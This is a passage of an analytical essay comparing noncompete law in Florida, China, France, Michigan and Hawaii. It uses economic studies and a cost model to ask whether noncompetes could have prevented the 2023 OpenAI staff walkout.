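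Moving only the headquarters to Florida would probably achieve little. The CHOICE Act is written to cover employees in other states if the company has its principal place of business in Florida and the contract names Florida law. But an engineer who stayed in San Francisco could use section 925 to void that choice of law, and section 16600 would void the noncompete. Each state's law is meant to override the other's, and Fisher Phillips' *Florida Clinches Spot as Most Enforcement-Friendly State for Non-Competes* suggests that the outcome may depend on who sues first. The lab can't avoid this by naming Delaware, where many American companies incorporate. In a case reported in Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), a federal judge in California disregarded the Delaware clause in a former chief executive's contract and voided his noncompete.

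The researchers themselves would therefore have to move to Florida and sign new contracts. They would have at least a week to consider the terms and would be told in writing that they could consult a lawyer. Competitors in San Francisco would be ready to hire them. Some would refuse to move, so the board might cause the departures it was trying to prevent.

It would be easier to hire new people in Florida or New York from the start. A lab there could recruit freely from California, while Californian labs would have trouble recruiting from it. But researchers with several offers would want compensation for the restriction. Suppose a researcher has an offer of $1 million a year from a San Francisco lab and thinks there is an even chance she will want to join a competitor after two years. A one-year unpaid noncompete would then cost her $500,000 on average, if she earned nothing while she waited.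 A New York lab would have to offer her about $250,000 a year more to make up for it. A Florida lab with a four-year noncompete would have to offer about $1 million a year more, doubling her salary. Neither figure includes the damage to her career from falling behind in her field.

Some researchers would accept less, because they don't expect to leave or don't read the contract closely. Google DeepMind still hires more people than it loses, despite its noncompetes in London. A wealthy lab could probably recruit on similar terms in New York. People who could work in San Francisco instead would be much harder to persuade to sign a four-year noncompete, and they are the people a frontier lab most wants to hire.

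## China and France: noncompetes that the employer must pay for

In China and France, an employer that wants to enforce a noncompete has to pay the former employee while it is in force. By contrast, a Florida employer can keep a researcher away from competitors for up to four years without paying her a salary. A board in China or France could keep departing researchers from joining a competitor, which OpenAI's directors could not do, but it would have to pay each of them.

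### Whom a Chinese employer can bind

Articles 23 and 24 of China's Labor Contract Law let an employer impose a noncompete on senior managers, senior technical staff and other people who owe it a duty of confidentiality (China Justice Observer, *Labor Contract Law of China (2012)*, 2012). The noncompete can cover starting a competitor as well as joining one. It can last up to two years after the job ends, and the employer must pay compensation every month during that time. Any employee can still resign on 30 days' written notice.

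China's statute doesn't set the amount of compensation. If the contract doesn't either, the national default is 30 percent of the employee's average monthly salary over her last 12 months, according to Chambers' *Employment 2025* (2025). The Shanghai government is stricter, telling employers in *Non-compete compensation standards clarified* (2025) that a noncompete is enforceable only if it includes a compensation clause.

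*China Employee Non-Compete Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Harris Sliwoski, warns that an employer that stops paying eventually loses the noncompete. Under a Supreme People's Court interpretation in force since 2021, a judge must release an employee who asks to be released if the employer is at fault for three months of nonpayment. An employee who joins a competitor after the first missed payment is therefore taking a risk.

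On August 1, 2025, China's Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation under which a noncompete has no effect on an employee who never had access to the employer's secrets, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Limits Non-Competes*. An employee who did have access can ask a judge to strike out any part of the clause that is out of proportion to what she knew, as the law firm Linklaters explains. A Beijing court applied the same idea when it dismissed a former employer's claim for 1.75 million yuan (about $245,000) against a livestreamer, according to China Daily's *Top court interpretation curbs misuse of non-compete clause* (2025).

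A month later, the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security (2025) issued compliance guidelines on noncompetes, *企业实施竞业限制合规指引*. It recommended that employers pay at least 30 percent of former salary, and generally at least 50 percent if the restriction lasts more than a year. It also advised them to list the forbidden companies where they can, and not to cover the whole country or the whole world without a good reason. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that the guidelines aren't legally binding.

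A Chinese lab can clearly bind the people who train its models with noncompetes. It would have more trouble binding a recruiter or an office manager, and many of OpenAI's 770 employees in November 2023 did not train models.

### Damages, and how employers catch people

An employee who breaks a noncompete owes the sum set in her contract. The ministry suggests capping that sum at five times the total compensation she would have received for honoring the noncompete. Under that cap, a researcher due 300,000 yuan for a one-year noncompete could owe up to 1.5 million yuan, or about $210,000.

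Courts do award large sums. Chen Shuo, a senior editor at Tencent, joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in breach of a six-month noncompete. In 2021 a Beijing court ordered him to pay 1.1 million yuan, including the return of compensation he had already received, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former Tencent employee ordered to pay US$167,000 for breaching non-compete pact*. Junior staff can lose more than they earned. A former employee of an online shopping platform told the news outlet Leida Caijing that they had earned less than 100,000 yuan there in all, then lost in court when the company claimed nearly 300,000. The technology site TMTPost published the interview as Leida Caijing's *困在竞业协议里的“打工人”，被大厂“上了一课”* (2026).

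A Chinese court can order a former employee to keep observing a noncompete in addition to paying for breaking it. In *入职与“老东家”关联公司有竞争关系的企业，劳动者被判赔50万*, 张 (2026) describes an accounting teacher who left an education group and taught the same four courses at a competitor. The court ordered him to return his compensation, pay 500,000 yuan, and keep observing the noncompete.

Noncompete claims in China seem to be growing. The carmaker XPeng is seeking nearly 10 million yuan from a former employee, including what he made by selling his company shares, according to 中国新闻周刊's *离职被索赔180万，不签协议就别入职！* (2026). Cui Can, a lawyer who organizes employees against noncompetes, told the magazine that companies once asked for 30,000 to 50,000 yuan and now often ask for 3 to 5 million. Cui sees the worst cases and is not neutral, but the number of disputes has also risen in one Beijing court, which closed 432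 between 2020 and June 2025, about twice as many as in the previous six years.

To win, the employer has to prove where the person now works. The online retailer Pinduoduo has regularly had former employees followed and filmed, according to the NZ Herald. The company showed one court a video of a man riding his electric bike to the office of a rival, Kuaishou, on seven working days in a row. Some employees hide their new jobs. 中国新闻周刊 describes a drug researcher in Hangzhou who used his spouse's name to take a job at a competitor and file patents. The ministry's guidelines let employers use public information, tips and exchanges with other companies in the industry. Their list is open-ended but doesn't include covert filming.

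A well-known AI researcher would be easier to find than a logistics manager, because her new employer usually wants to publicize the hire.

Separately from noncompetes, ByteDance also punishes leaks. In the first quarter of 2026 it dismissed 80 employees, 45 of them over information security, according to 每日经济新闻's *字节跳动通报：80名员工被辞退！* (2026). In one case an employee had lent his company account to a former colleague at a competitor, who used it to download confidential files. ByteDance sued both men, docked their stock options and put them on an industry blacklist. A California employer could bring a similar suit, but a shared blacklist would be a much greater legal risk there.

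### AI researchers who moved anyway

Senior researchers still move between Chinese AI companies despite these rules. The case closest to OpenAI's is that of Zhou Chang, who led work on large models at Alibaba. He reportedly joined ByteDance in October 2024 for a salary of at least 10 million yuan a year, and more than ten colleagues reportedly went with him. According to TechNode (2024), Alibaba began arbitration against Zhou over his noncompete in November, after he had started the new job. Neither company appears to have announced the outcome.

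In 2026, Alibaba lost more of the team behind Qwen, its main model family. Lin Junyang, the technical leader, and Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, resigned on the same day in March, according to Caixin's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026). Another core Qwen researcher was reportedly joining ByteDance, according to DIGITIMES.

Several researchers also left DeepSeek, the Hangzhou lab, in the months before its first outside funding. 冯 (2026), in *DeepSeek无人创业*, lists four.

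| Researcher | New employer | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | Xiaomi | November 2025 |
| Wang Bingxuan | Tencent | Late 2025 |
| Ruan Chong | DeepRoute, a self-driving company | January 2026 |
| Guo Daya | ByteDance | April 2026 |

At least three of the four went to companies that develop their own large models. It isn't known whether any of them had a noncompete or, if so, whether DeepSeek waived it or their new employers took the risk of hiring them anyway.

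冯 reports that departures have become rare since DeepSeek raised money, and attributes this to stock options. The company has a few hundred employees and a valuation of more than 500 billion yuan (about $70 billion), so a senior researcher who leaves may give up a great deal of money. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, also required investors in the first round to promise not to hire DeepSeek's staff or fund their startups, according to 李 (2026) in *DeepSeek急急急缺人！外国人也要*.

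### Limits on travel

Some Chinese researchers also face limits on foreign travel, separate from their noncompetes. Osawa and Liu first reported in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* that DeepSeek had restricted some of its research staff. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, employees working on its models had to hand in their passports, and it was unclear whether the company or the government had decided this.

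The practice later spread to other private companies, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. By September 2026, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed Beijing's permission for even a short trip abroad, according to Bloomberg's sources, as summarized by InternetUA. New State Council rules that took effect that month allow exit bans on citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security" (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

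A travel limit can stop a DeepSeek researcher from taking a job in San Francisco, and a court there can't help her if she has no passport. But it doesn't stop her from joining ByteDance in Beijing, so it protects the country against losing researchers more than it protects a company against losing staff to a domestic competitor. It also gives the company's board little leverage of its own if officials decide who may travel.

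### The French conditions

France has no general statute on noncompetes. The conditions for a valid clause come mainly from three judgments that its highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, issued on July 10, 2002. The clause must be indispensable to protecting the employer's legitimate interests. It must be limited in time and place, and it must take account of the employee's job, so that she can still find work that suits her training. The employer must also pay her for observing it. A clause that fails any of these conditions is void.

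French courts treat a token payment as no payment. Collective agreements set the minimum in some industries, and elsewhere contracts often provide between a quarter and half of salary. The employer owes the money even if the employee resigned or quickly found another job that doesn't compete. If the employer doesn't pay, the employee is free to work for a competitor.

An employer may waive the noncompete to avoid paying compensation, but only if the contract or a collective agreement allows this, or if the employee agrees. If the employee leaves without working her notice period, the employer must waive by the day she leaves. French courts disregard a term that lets the employer waive at any time during the restriction. Without these limits, she could turn down other jobs for months and then lose her compensation.

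China gives employers more freedom to cancel a noncompete. The ministry's guidelines let them cancel at no cost before it starts, or partway through by paying roughly three extra months of compensation.

Mistral, the Paris AI lab that Vanham and Gordon used as their French example, has not published its contracts. It could very probably show a legitimate interest in binding a researcher who knows how it trains its models, but setting the geographic scope of her noncompete would be harder. A clause limited to France would keep her out of Google's and Meta's Paris offices but let her work in London. A worldwide one would prevent that, but it would leave her few jobs in her field, and a judge might find it void.

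Notice periods could matter as much as noncompetes. Engineers and managers in France commonly owe three months' notice, so even a Mistral researcher with no noncompete might have to wait that long after resigning before starting elsewhere.

### What it would cost to bind 700 people

The figures below are for a hypothetical lab with 700 researchers, all of whom earn $400,000 a year and have signed valid noncompetes. The French figures are based on compensation of a third of salary and exclude social security charges.

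| | One researcher | 50 researchers | All 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 12 months at 30 percent | $120,000 | $6 million | $84 million |
| China, 24 months at 50 percent | $400,000 | $20 million | $280 million |
| France, 12 months at a third | $133,000 | $6.7 million | $93 million |

The lab pays $120,000 per person in every column, but it gets less for the money when everyone leaves. When one researcher leaves, the work of the other 699 funds her compensation, and the payment keeps a competitor from learning methods the lab still uses. When all 700 leave, the lab pays $84 million to keep those methods from a competitor, but has nobody left to use them or build its next model.

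The company saves $280 million a year in salaries, which would cover the compensation if it hired no replacements. But to keep operating, it has to hire new people. If it replaced everyone at the same pay, its annual wage bill would rise from $280 million to $364 million, and the extra $84 million would go to former employees who do no work for it.

Even so, a large lab could afford the payments. The cheapest option in the table would have cost OpenAI about one month's revenue in late 2023. The bigger difficulty is that a lab needs people to run the service that brings in its revenue. If a Chinese lab ran out of money and stopped paying, its noncompetes would start to lose force within months. Staff who expected this would have less reason to fear the noncompetes.

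A sensible board would bind only the 50 of the 700 who know most about training the next model, pay them $6 million and waive the other noncompetes. That would damage the competitor's plans at a price any frontier lab could afford. But it would also free 650 people to leave at once, and a board trying to stop a walkout would be reluctant to announce that.

### Would the revolt have been "dead in the water"?

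Chinese law allows a noncompete of up to two years, as Vanham and Gordon wrote. They called the French situation "not much different", but French law sets no fixed maximum. They also did not mention that employers in both countries must keep paying for the restriction. If a board learns that its staff want to leave, it also can't impose noncompetes on those who never signed them.

Valid noncompetes would have weakened the OpenAI employees' threat to leave. A company like Microsoft could not have offered 700 people jobs starting the next morning without exposing each of them to a legal claim. Many who signed the employees' letter because they risked nothing by signing might have hesitated.

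But a rich competitor can cover much of that risk. A researcher with a 12-month noncompete in the example above would owe $600,000 in damages at the ceiling the Chinese ministry suggests, and 700 of them would owe $420 million. That is less than 2 percent of the $25 billion Microsoft expected to spend on absorbing OpenAI's team. The remaining risk is an order to stop work, like the one against the accounting teacher. The lab would have to bring hundreds of cases to get such orders against everyone, and Zhou was already at ByteDance when Alibaba brought its case.

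Mistral's founding is evidence against the claim as it applies to France. Its three founders left Google DeepMind and Meta in Paris and started a direct competitor in 2023. French law did not stop them, though their contracts aren't public and their case doesn't show that a whole staff could do the same.

Liang's demand on DeepSeek's investors is closer than a noncompete to what OpenAI's board lacked. To hold hundreds of employees to noncompetes, a lab must pay each of them and perhaps sue. To get a promise from its main investor not to hire them, the lab only has to make concessions in the negotiations. OpenAI's main investor was Microsoft, and Nadella's public offer suggests that Microsoft had never made such a promise.

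## Michigan in 1985 and Hawaii in 2015: what happened when the law changed

Researchers have left Alibaba and Google DeepMind even though employers in China and London can use noncompetes. Noncompetes may still have reduced departures, but nobody knows how many more people would have left without them. Staff change jobs rapidly in San Francisco, but California's ban isn't necessarily the cause. The city also has an unusual number of AI companies and investors, which would make changing jobs easier under any law.

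Before economists studied Michigan and Hawaii, most of the argument about noncompetes was about California and Massachusetts. Economists can learn more from a state that changed its law while little else changed, by comparing it with states that kept theirs. Michigan began to enforce noncompetes in 1985, apparently by accident, and Hawaii banned them for technology workers in 2015.

### Silicon Valley and Route 128

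Silicon Valley's main competitor in the early computer industry was the group of companies along Route 128, a highway around Boston. AnnaLee Saxenian, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued that engineers in Silicon Valley moved between companies while those in Boston stayed at theirs. She attributed this to a difference in culture, according to an article republished by Stanford Law School.

Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, suggested that the difference in law may have come first. When an engineer changes jobs, her old employer loses some of its knowledge to the new one, but it also gains knowledge from the people it hires. Each company would prefer to keep its own staff while hiring everyone else's, and California's ban stops all of them from using noncompetes to do this. Gilson thought California had this rule by historical accident,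 since its legislators adopted it long before there was a technology industry to encourage.

In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested part of this argument with monthly government survey data. They found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed jobs more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates in California's other computer clusters were similar to Silicon Valley's, which suggests that state law matters and not only the valley's culture. But outside the computer industry, job changes were no more common in California than elsewhere, although the ban covers almost every occupation. They thought computer engineers might gain more from moving because their skills transfer easily between companies. They also warned that they had no direct evidence that the ban explained the difference.

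Defenders of the common law's reasonableness test think Gilson overstates the law's role. They point out that California's ban was less complete during Silicon Valley's rise than it is now. Federal courts allowed some narrow restraints until *Edwards* in 2008, and it was unclear until at least 2002 whether an employer could rely on inevitable disclosure. In 1996 the chipmaker AMD used that doctrine to keep more than a dozen former employees out of certain jobs at Hyundai. Engineers around Boston also often changed jobs and founded companies in the 1970s and 1980s. On this view, Route 128 fell behind mainly because its companies made minicomputers and customers switched to personal computers.

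These are strong objections to using two regions as proof, but they don't show that the law was irrelevant. Marx and Fleming's *Non-compete Agreements* describes a 2011 study by Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson, which found that venture capital produced fewer patents, new businesses and jobs in states that enforce noncompetes. The result held when they left California out. Samila is the professor whom Vanham and Gordon credited in their article. His study supports their view that noncompetes matter to technology companies, but it measures what venture capital produces, not whether staff can force out a board.

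### Michigan's accidental repeal

From 1905, Michigan had a noncompete ban much like California's. On March 27, 1985, its legislature passed an antitrust reform that repealed several old statutes, including the one containing the ban. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found more than 20 pages of legislative analysis of the reform, none of which mentioned noncompetes. Louis Rabaut, a Michigan employment lawyer at the time, told them that "we were not even thinking about noncompete language".

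Lawyers soon noticed the change and wrote about it in the state bar's journal. In 1987 the legislature added a reasonableness test, retroactive to 1985, but did not restore the ban.

Michigan's accidental repeal is easier for economists to interpret than a deliberate change would be. If a legislature allows noncompetes because companies are complaining about losing staff, any later change in job moves might be due to whatever caused the complaints. Michigan's repeal was not a response to how often inventors changed jobs, and they had no reason to expect it.

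Marx and colleagues followed inventors through patents, which list the inventor's name and hometown and usually the company that owns the invention. They counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. Their data covered 98,468 people who, before Michigan's reform, had patented in Michigan or in one of ten states they classified as not enforcing noncompetes: Alaska, California, Connecticut, Minnesota, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Washington and West Virginia. Between 1960 and 2006 these inventors had 372,908 patents and made 27,478 moves between employers in the same state.

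The comparison states show what might have happened in Michigan without the repeal. In the version of the study published in 2009, the rate at which inventors changed jobs rose from 7.18 to 8.98 percent in Michigan and from 7.95 to 10.80 percent in the comparison states. If Michigan's rate had grown as fast as theirs, it would have reached about 9.75 percent, so the actual rate was about 8 percent lower than expected. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*.

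Marx and Fleming later put the effect at 8.1 percent. The 2008 draft had given 19.8 percent for inventors outside the car industry, after adjusting for more differences between the groups. Other economists cite 15.4 percent for the published study. The estimates are all in the same direction, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

The effect was larger for specialists. In the 2008 draft, an inventor one standard deviation more specialized than average was a further 12.4 percent less likely to move after the repeal. Marx and colleagues compare a general programmer with a scientist who works on speech recognition. The programmer can move to an industry where her old employer doesn't compete, but nearly everyone who wants to hire the scientist competes with her employer. A researcher who knows how to train frontier models is much more like the scientist.

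### Inventors who left the state

Noncompetes may also make people leave a state. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) used the same repeal to study moves from Michigan to the ten comparison states. The table gives the share of patents that showed an inventor had changed both employer and state, counting only moves to non-enforcing states.

| Inventors | Where they started | Before the repeal | After the repeal |
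|---|---|---|---|
| All | Michigan | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| All | Comparison states | 0.20% | 0.13% |
| With more collaborators than the median | Michigan | 0.21% | 0.51% |
| With more collaborators than the median | Comparison states | 0.29% | 0.20% |
| With the median number or fewer | Michigan | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| With the median number or fewer | Comparison states | 0.17% | 0.11% |

The rate more than doubled for Michigan's most collaborative inventors and fell slightly for the rest. Inventors whose patents were cited more often were also more likely to leave, relative to similar inventors in the comparison states. Marx and colleagues think these inventors lose more by being tied to one employer and hear of more jobs elsewhere. If so, a lab that relied on noncompetes might have the most trouble keeping the researchers whom colleagues would follow.

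Marx and colleagues tested whether people were leaving Michigan because its car industry was in trouble, or moving to California for other reasons. The result held when they left out the industries declining in Michigan, and when they left out moves to California. They found no similar increase among inventors who moved to another state without changing employer, since a noncompete doesn't apply to them. When they ran the analysis as if Ohio had changed its law instead, the effect disappeared.

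Marx and colleagues also met an engineer at an internet-search company in New York who had an offer from a competitor with an office nearby. His employer threatened to sue, so the competitor moved the job to California. He told them the noncompete "is the only reason I'm working in California today". Such a move doesn't always work, as Michael Hermalyn found when he left DraftKings.

### Objections to the Michigan studies

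The most damaging criticism is that Marx and colleagues assumed noncompetes signed before 1985 became enforceable immediately. But the reform preserved the old law for existing liabilities, and Michigan's courts still refused to enforce noncompetes signed under the ban. Employers had to get a new agreement from each existing employee, which would have taken time. The effect should therefore have grown gradually as people signed, but Marx and colleagues found that it was strong in the first years and then weakened.

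Rabaut's account may explain why the effect weakened. On a scale from 1 to 10, he rated the enforceability of Michigan's noncompetes at 1 before the repeal, 8 just after it and between 4 and 6 later. He attributed the later drop to judges who "got sick of noncompetes". Some employers also lost enthusiasm when they realized the clauses made it harder to hire. His account does not explain why the effect was strong at first. Inventors may have heard about the repeal and wrongly assumed that their old contracts now bound them, but nobody has data on what they had signed or believed.

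Critics also dispute the choice of comparison states. They argue that only California and North Dakota refused to enforce noncompetes throughout the period, and that courts in the others used some version of the reasonableness test. One legal ranking for 1991 listed Connecticut as the fourth-strongest enforcer of noncompetes and Washington as the eighth.

This matters more for the study of inventors who left Michigan than for the study of moves within a state. The within-state study only needs comparison states whose law stayed the same, whatever that law was. But if Connecticut and Washington enforced noncompetes, inventors who left Michigan for those states were not moving to a state with a ban. The numbers are also small, with only about 20 to 25 extra departures a year to the supposedly non-enforcing states.

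There is therefore moderately good evidence that Michigan's repeal made inventors change employers less often within the state. The evidence that it drove the best of them away is weaker, though people in their position might be expected to leave.

### Hawaii's ban for technology workers

Hawaii deliberately changed its law in the opposite direction. From July 1, 2015, it banned noncompete and nonsolicitation clauses in new employment contracts at technology businesses, defined as those that earn most of their income from software or information technology. Legislators said restrictive contracts were driving skilled workers out of the state and discouraging them from founding companies.

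In *Locked In?* (2022), Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues used payroll records from 2013 to early 2017 to measure the effects of Hawaii's ban. They compared Hawaii's technology workers with workers in the state's other industries and with technology workers in other states. They combined the two comparisons so that a boom in Hawaii or in technology would not be mistaken for an effect of the ban.

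In the combined comparison, the share of technology workers who left their jobs each quarter rose by about 1 percentage point from its pre-ban average of 9.1 percent, an increase of about 11 percent. Monthly pay rose by 4.2 percent for new hires but only 0.7 percent for all technology workers. The difference makes sense because the ban did not cover existing contracts and employers seldom renegotiate pay in the middle of a job.

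Much of the effect came soon after the ban. New hires' pay was about 5.5 percent higher in the first year but only 1.7 percent higher in the next three quarters. The effect on departures also fell, from about 1.1 percentage points to 0.7. People who had been waiting to leave may have done so as soon as they could, or employers elsewhere in Hawaii may have raised pay to compete, but the data end too early to tell.

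Hawaii is a better test of a ban than Michigan because its law banned noncompetes and applied to software workers. But Hawaii is a small, remote state where an engineer may have few other employers to choose from. The law also banned clauses that stop departing workers from recruiting colleagues, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes. It also counts everyone who left a job, including those who were laid off or retired, and doesn't show who joined a competitor.

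Balasubramanian and colleagues checked the result against records for 30 states from 1991 to 2008. Eight years after starting a job, technology workers in a state with average noncompete enforcement had held about 8 percent fewer jobs than similar workers in a state that did not enforce noncompetes, and had earned 4.6 percent less in total. The study has some of the same weaknesses as a comparison of California with Massachusetts, though it uses other workers in the same state to allow for local differences.

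Austria banned noncompetes for lower-paid workers in 2006, with similar results. A 2024 study by Young, cited by the CMA, found that these workers then changed jobs more often, and that many of the extra moves were to better companies or better pay. Everyone in the study earned far less than an AI researcher.

### Clauses that work although they are void

A noncompete can keep someone in her job even if no court would enforce it. *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2018) analyzes a 2014 survey of 11,505 American workers. Among people with a noncompete who had turned down an offer from a competitor, about 40 percent said the clause was a factor. Whether they saw it as an obstacle depended much more on what they believed about enforcement and what their employer had told them than on how strictly their state enforced such clauses.

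People who expected their employer to sue and a court to enforce the noncompete were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of it. People whose employer had reminded them of the noncompete were 39 points more likely to do so, and once Starr and colleagues controlled for reminders, beliefs mattered much less. But employers might be most likely to remind the people they have the strongest case against, so the reminder may not have caused the whole difference.

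In the published version, *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), noncompetes were associated with fewer job moves and more moves to companies that did not compete, whether or not the state enforced them. These results compare people who signed with people who didn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, employers may use noncompetes mainly for jobs that people rarely leave.

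Interviews help show how fear of a noncompete can change careers without a lawsuit. Marx interviewed 52 inventors in speech recognition, a field that is now part of AI. Of those who had signed a noncompete and then changed jobs, a quarter left the field, often for lower pay. Marx and Fleming report that none of the people who left the field or took other steps because of a noncompete had been sued. One founder recalled that his employees regularly asked themselves what they would do for two years if they "couldn't do speech recognition".

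California employers still use void noncompetes. A 2019 study found that 29.3 percent of companies based in California had all their workers sign them, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organization. In an experiment described in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2024), Prescott and Starr told employees whether their noncompetes were enforceable. This changed what employees believed and how they expected to behave, but those with unenforceable noncompetes still considered them when deciding whether they would take a new job. The notices that California required employers to send may therefore not have removed the whole effect of void noncompetes on workers' decisions.

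This research appears to conflict with the Michigan studies, because if void noncompetes deter people about as much as valid ones, Michigan's repeal should have changed little. Both findings could be right if the repeal led more employers to use noncompetes, remind people of them and threaten to sue. In that case, the law mattered mainly by changing how employers behaved.

Void noncompete clauses probably would not stop a frontier lab's staff from leaving in a crisis. An engineer reading her contract alone may believe the clause is enforceable, but several hundred colleagues discussing the same contract will soon find someone who knows California law. A company that wants to hire them all has lawyers who can explain the law to them. Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff also gave them little reason to doubt that Microsoft would take the legal risk.

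### Training and pay

The main economic argument for noncompetes is that they encourage employers to train people. An employer that spends heavily on training an engineer loses the benefit if a competitor hires her a month later. If she can't join a competitor for a year, the employer can expect to recover more of that money and may spend more on training her.

Starr (2015), in *Consider This*, looked at occupations in which employers often go to court over noncompetes. He estimated that moving from no enforcement to the strictest enforcement would increase employer-paid training by at least 13.7 percent and reduce wages by 2.35 percent.

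Employees may also invest less in their own skills if they can't use them at a competitor. Mark Garmaise studied executives at American public companies, and Marx and Fleming report that his results support a model in which strict enforcement leads companies to invest more in their managers' skills and managers to invest less in their own. Garmaise also found that companies spent less on research and development where noncompetes were easier to enforce, whereas defenders of noncompetes would expect them to spend more.

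The effect on pay may differ for people at the top. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite two studies finding that chief executives, and physicians with noncompetes, earned more in states with stricter enforcement. People in a strong bargaining position may demand a higher salary in return for signing. Most engineers get little chance to do this. In Marx's survey of 1,029 members of an engineering society, nearly 70 percent of those asked to sign a noncompete were asked only after they had accepted the job offer.

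A star AI researcher whose lawyer negotiates her contract is more like the chief executives than these engineers. If her lab were in New York, she could ask for more money before agreeing to a noncompete. A junior researcher might discover the clause on her first day, after turning down her other offers.

### Whether bans lead to more trade-secret suits

Greenwood, Kobayashi and Starr used bans in American states to test whether employers that lose their noncompetes sue over trade secrets instead. They found that the bans did not increase trade secret litigation (*Can You Keep a Secret? Banning Noncompetes Does Not Increase Trade Secret Litigation*). This counts against the expectation of Nathan and colleagues that such suits may increase in California.

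This evidence is less reassuring for AI researchers than for most workers. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *Noncompete Clauses* (2023), the state bans passed since 2015 covered physicians, technology workers and people below a pay threshold. Unlike AI researchers, low-paid workers seldom know a trade secret worth suing over, so a ban covering only them would probably cause few suits. California's ban is too old for this kind of study, and the suits by xAI and Apple may simply reflect how much AI companies now have to lose.

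### From individual moves to a walkout

The studies measure how often people change jobs in ordinary times. Hawaii's increase of about 1 percentage point per quarter, applied to the 770 people OpenAI employed in November 2023, would mean seven or eight extra departures every three months. That would be a minor problem for a board, but OpenAI's directors faced losing nearly everyone at once.

Noncompetes could have removed more than 8 or 11 percent of the names on the staff letter, because those averages treat each person's move as a separate decision, while in a walkout people watch what their colleagues do. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers. One will leave whatever happens, another will leave once one colleague has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on, until all 100 have left. If a noncompete makes the second researcher slightly more cautious, so that she waits for two colleagues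 to go instead of one, only the first researcher leaves.

The same noncompete might have no effect in a different lab. If 90 of the 100 researchers have already agreed to resign together, making one of them slightly more cautious won't change the result. A small effect on individuals can therefore have a very large effect on a group or none, depending on how many people are waiting for somebody else to go first. Rosie Campbell, who signed OpenAI's letter mainly to keep the company together, was probably more like the cautious researcher than the committed ones.

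Frontier researchers are also much richer than the typical worker in these studies. Marx and Fleming give the example of Vic Gundotra, a Microsoft executive who agreed to join Google in 2006 and chose not to fight his noncompete. He spent a year out of work under an undisclosed financial arrangement with Google. Companies can also pay to end the wait. Nortel paid Motorola $11 million to release an executive it wanted as chief executive. A large AI company could easily make such payments for a few people, but Microsoft would have needed the consent of OpenAI's board to buy out 700 noncompetes, and the board would have had strong reasons to refuse.

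Specialization has the opposite effect from wealth, since noncompetes seem to have restrained Michigan's specialists most. The Michigan and Hawaii data can't show how these effects balance, because they don't track people who were both very highly paid and very specialized.

Patent data are also a poor measure of delay. If an inventor filed one patent before leaving and her next one two years later at a competitor, the data might not show whether she moved immediately or first waited out a one-year noncompete. For a board facing a walkout, how long employees have to wait could matter more than whether they eventually move.

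Noncompetes may also affect which employers people move to. After Michigan repealed its noncompete ban, according to Marx and Fleming, inventors who changed jobs were considerably more likely to join larger companies, which can better afford a lawsuit. If the same were true of AI researchers, enforceable noncompetes would have made it harder for OpenAI's staff to follow Altman to a new startup, but might have made Microsoft even more attractive by comparison.

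## The same walkout under five legal systems

No economist seems to have measured how a noncompete affects a whole staff that threatens to leave at once, so comparing OpenAI with a lab in London or Paris requires a model. Its figures are illustrative unless a source is named. The model can show which costs matter most and how people's decisions affect one another, but it can't predict how many would have left.

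### What it costs one researcher to leave

A researcher's cost of exit, C, is the sum of four losses:

C = (u × S × T) + E + (p × L) + K

S is her yearly salary, T is the number of years she can't work for a competitor, and u is the fraction of her salary she goes without during that time. E is the value of the shares she gives up, p is the chance that her old lab sues her, and L is what the lawsuit would cost her. K is what she loses because her skills go out of date while she waits.

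She earns $400,000 a year in salary and $800,000 in shares. The ratio is similar at OpenAI's British subsidiary, which spent £258 million on its 110 staff in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). That included £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares (BriefTea, *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*). The average salary there was about £790,000, so a real OpenAI researcher might lose more than twice as much as the one in this example.

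Her new employer replaces the unvested shares she leaves behind, as Microsoft planned to do for OpenAI's staff, so she loses only the shares she would have earned while waiting. A year away from research costs her $300,000 in future earnings. She takes no files and obeys any valid noncompete, which keeps the chance of a lawsuit at 2 percent. A lawsuit would cost her $500,000, so the expected cost is $10,000. She does no other paid work while she waits.

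In England she spends three months on garden leave, with full pay and vesting, followed by three unpaid months under a noncompete. In Florida her unpaid noncompete lasts four years, the longest the CHOICE Act allows. In China and France she works her notice period and then waits 12 months, paid 30 percent of her salary in China and a third in France.

| | Unpaid salary | Shares | Risk of a lawsuit | Skills | Total |
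|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| England | $100,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 | $150,000 | $460,000 |
| France | $267,000 | $800,000 | $10,000 | $300,000 | $1.38 million |
| China | $280,000 | $800,000 | $10,000 | $300,000 | $1.39 million |
| Florida | $1.6 million | $3.2 million | $10,000 | $1.2 million | $6.01 million |

The Florida total is too high for most people, because few would go four years without working. If she took a job outside AI at the same salary but without shares, she would lose about $4.4 million.

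Shares are her largest loss wherever she has to wait a year or more. Chinese and French law base the required compensation on salary, so it covers little of what a researcher at a frontier lab loses. In China she receives $120,000 and still loses more than ten times that amount.

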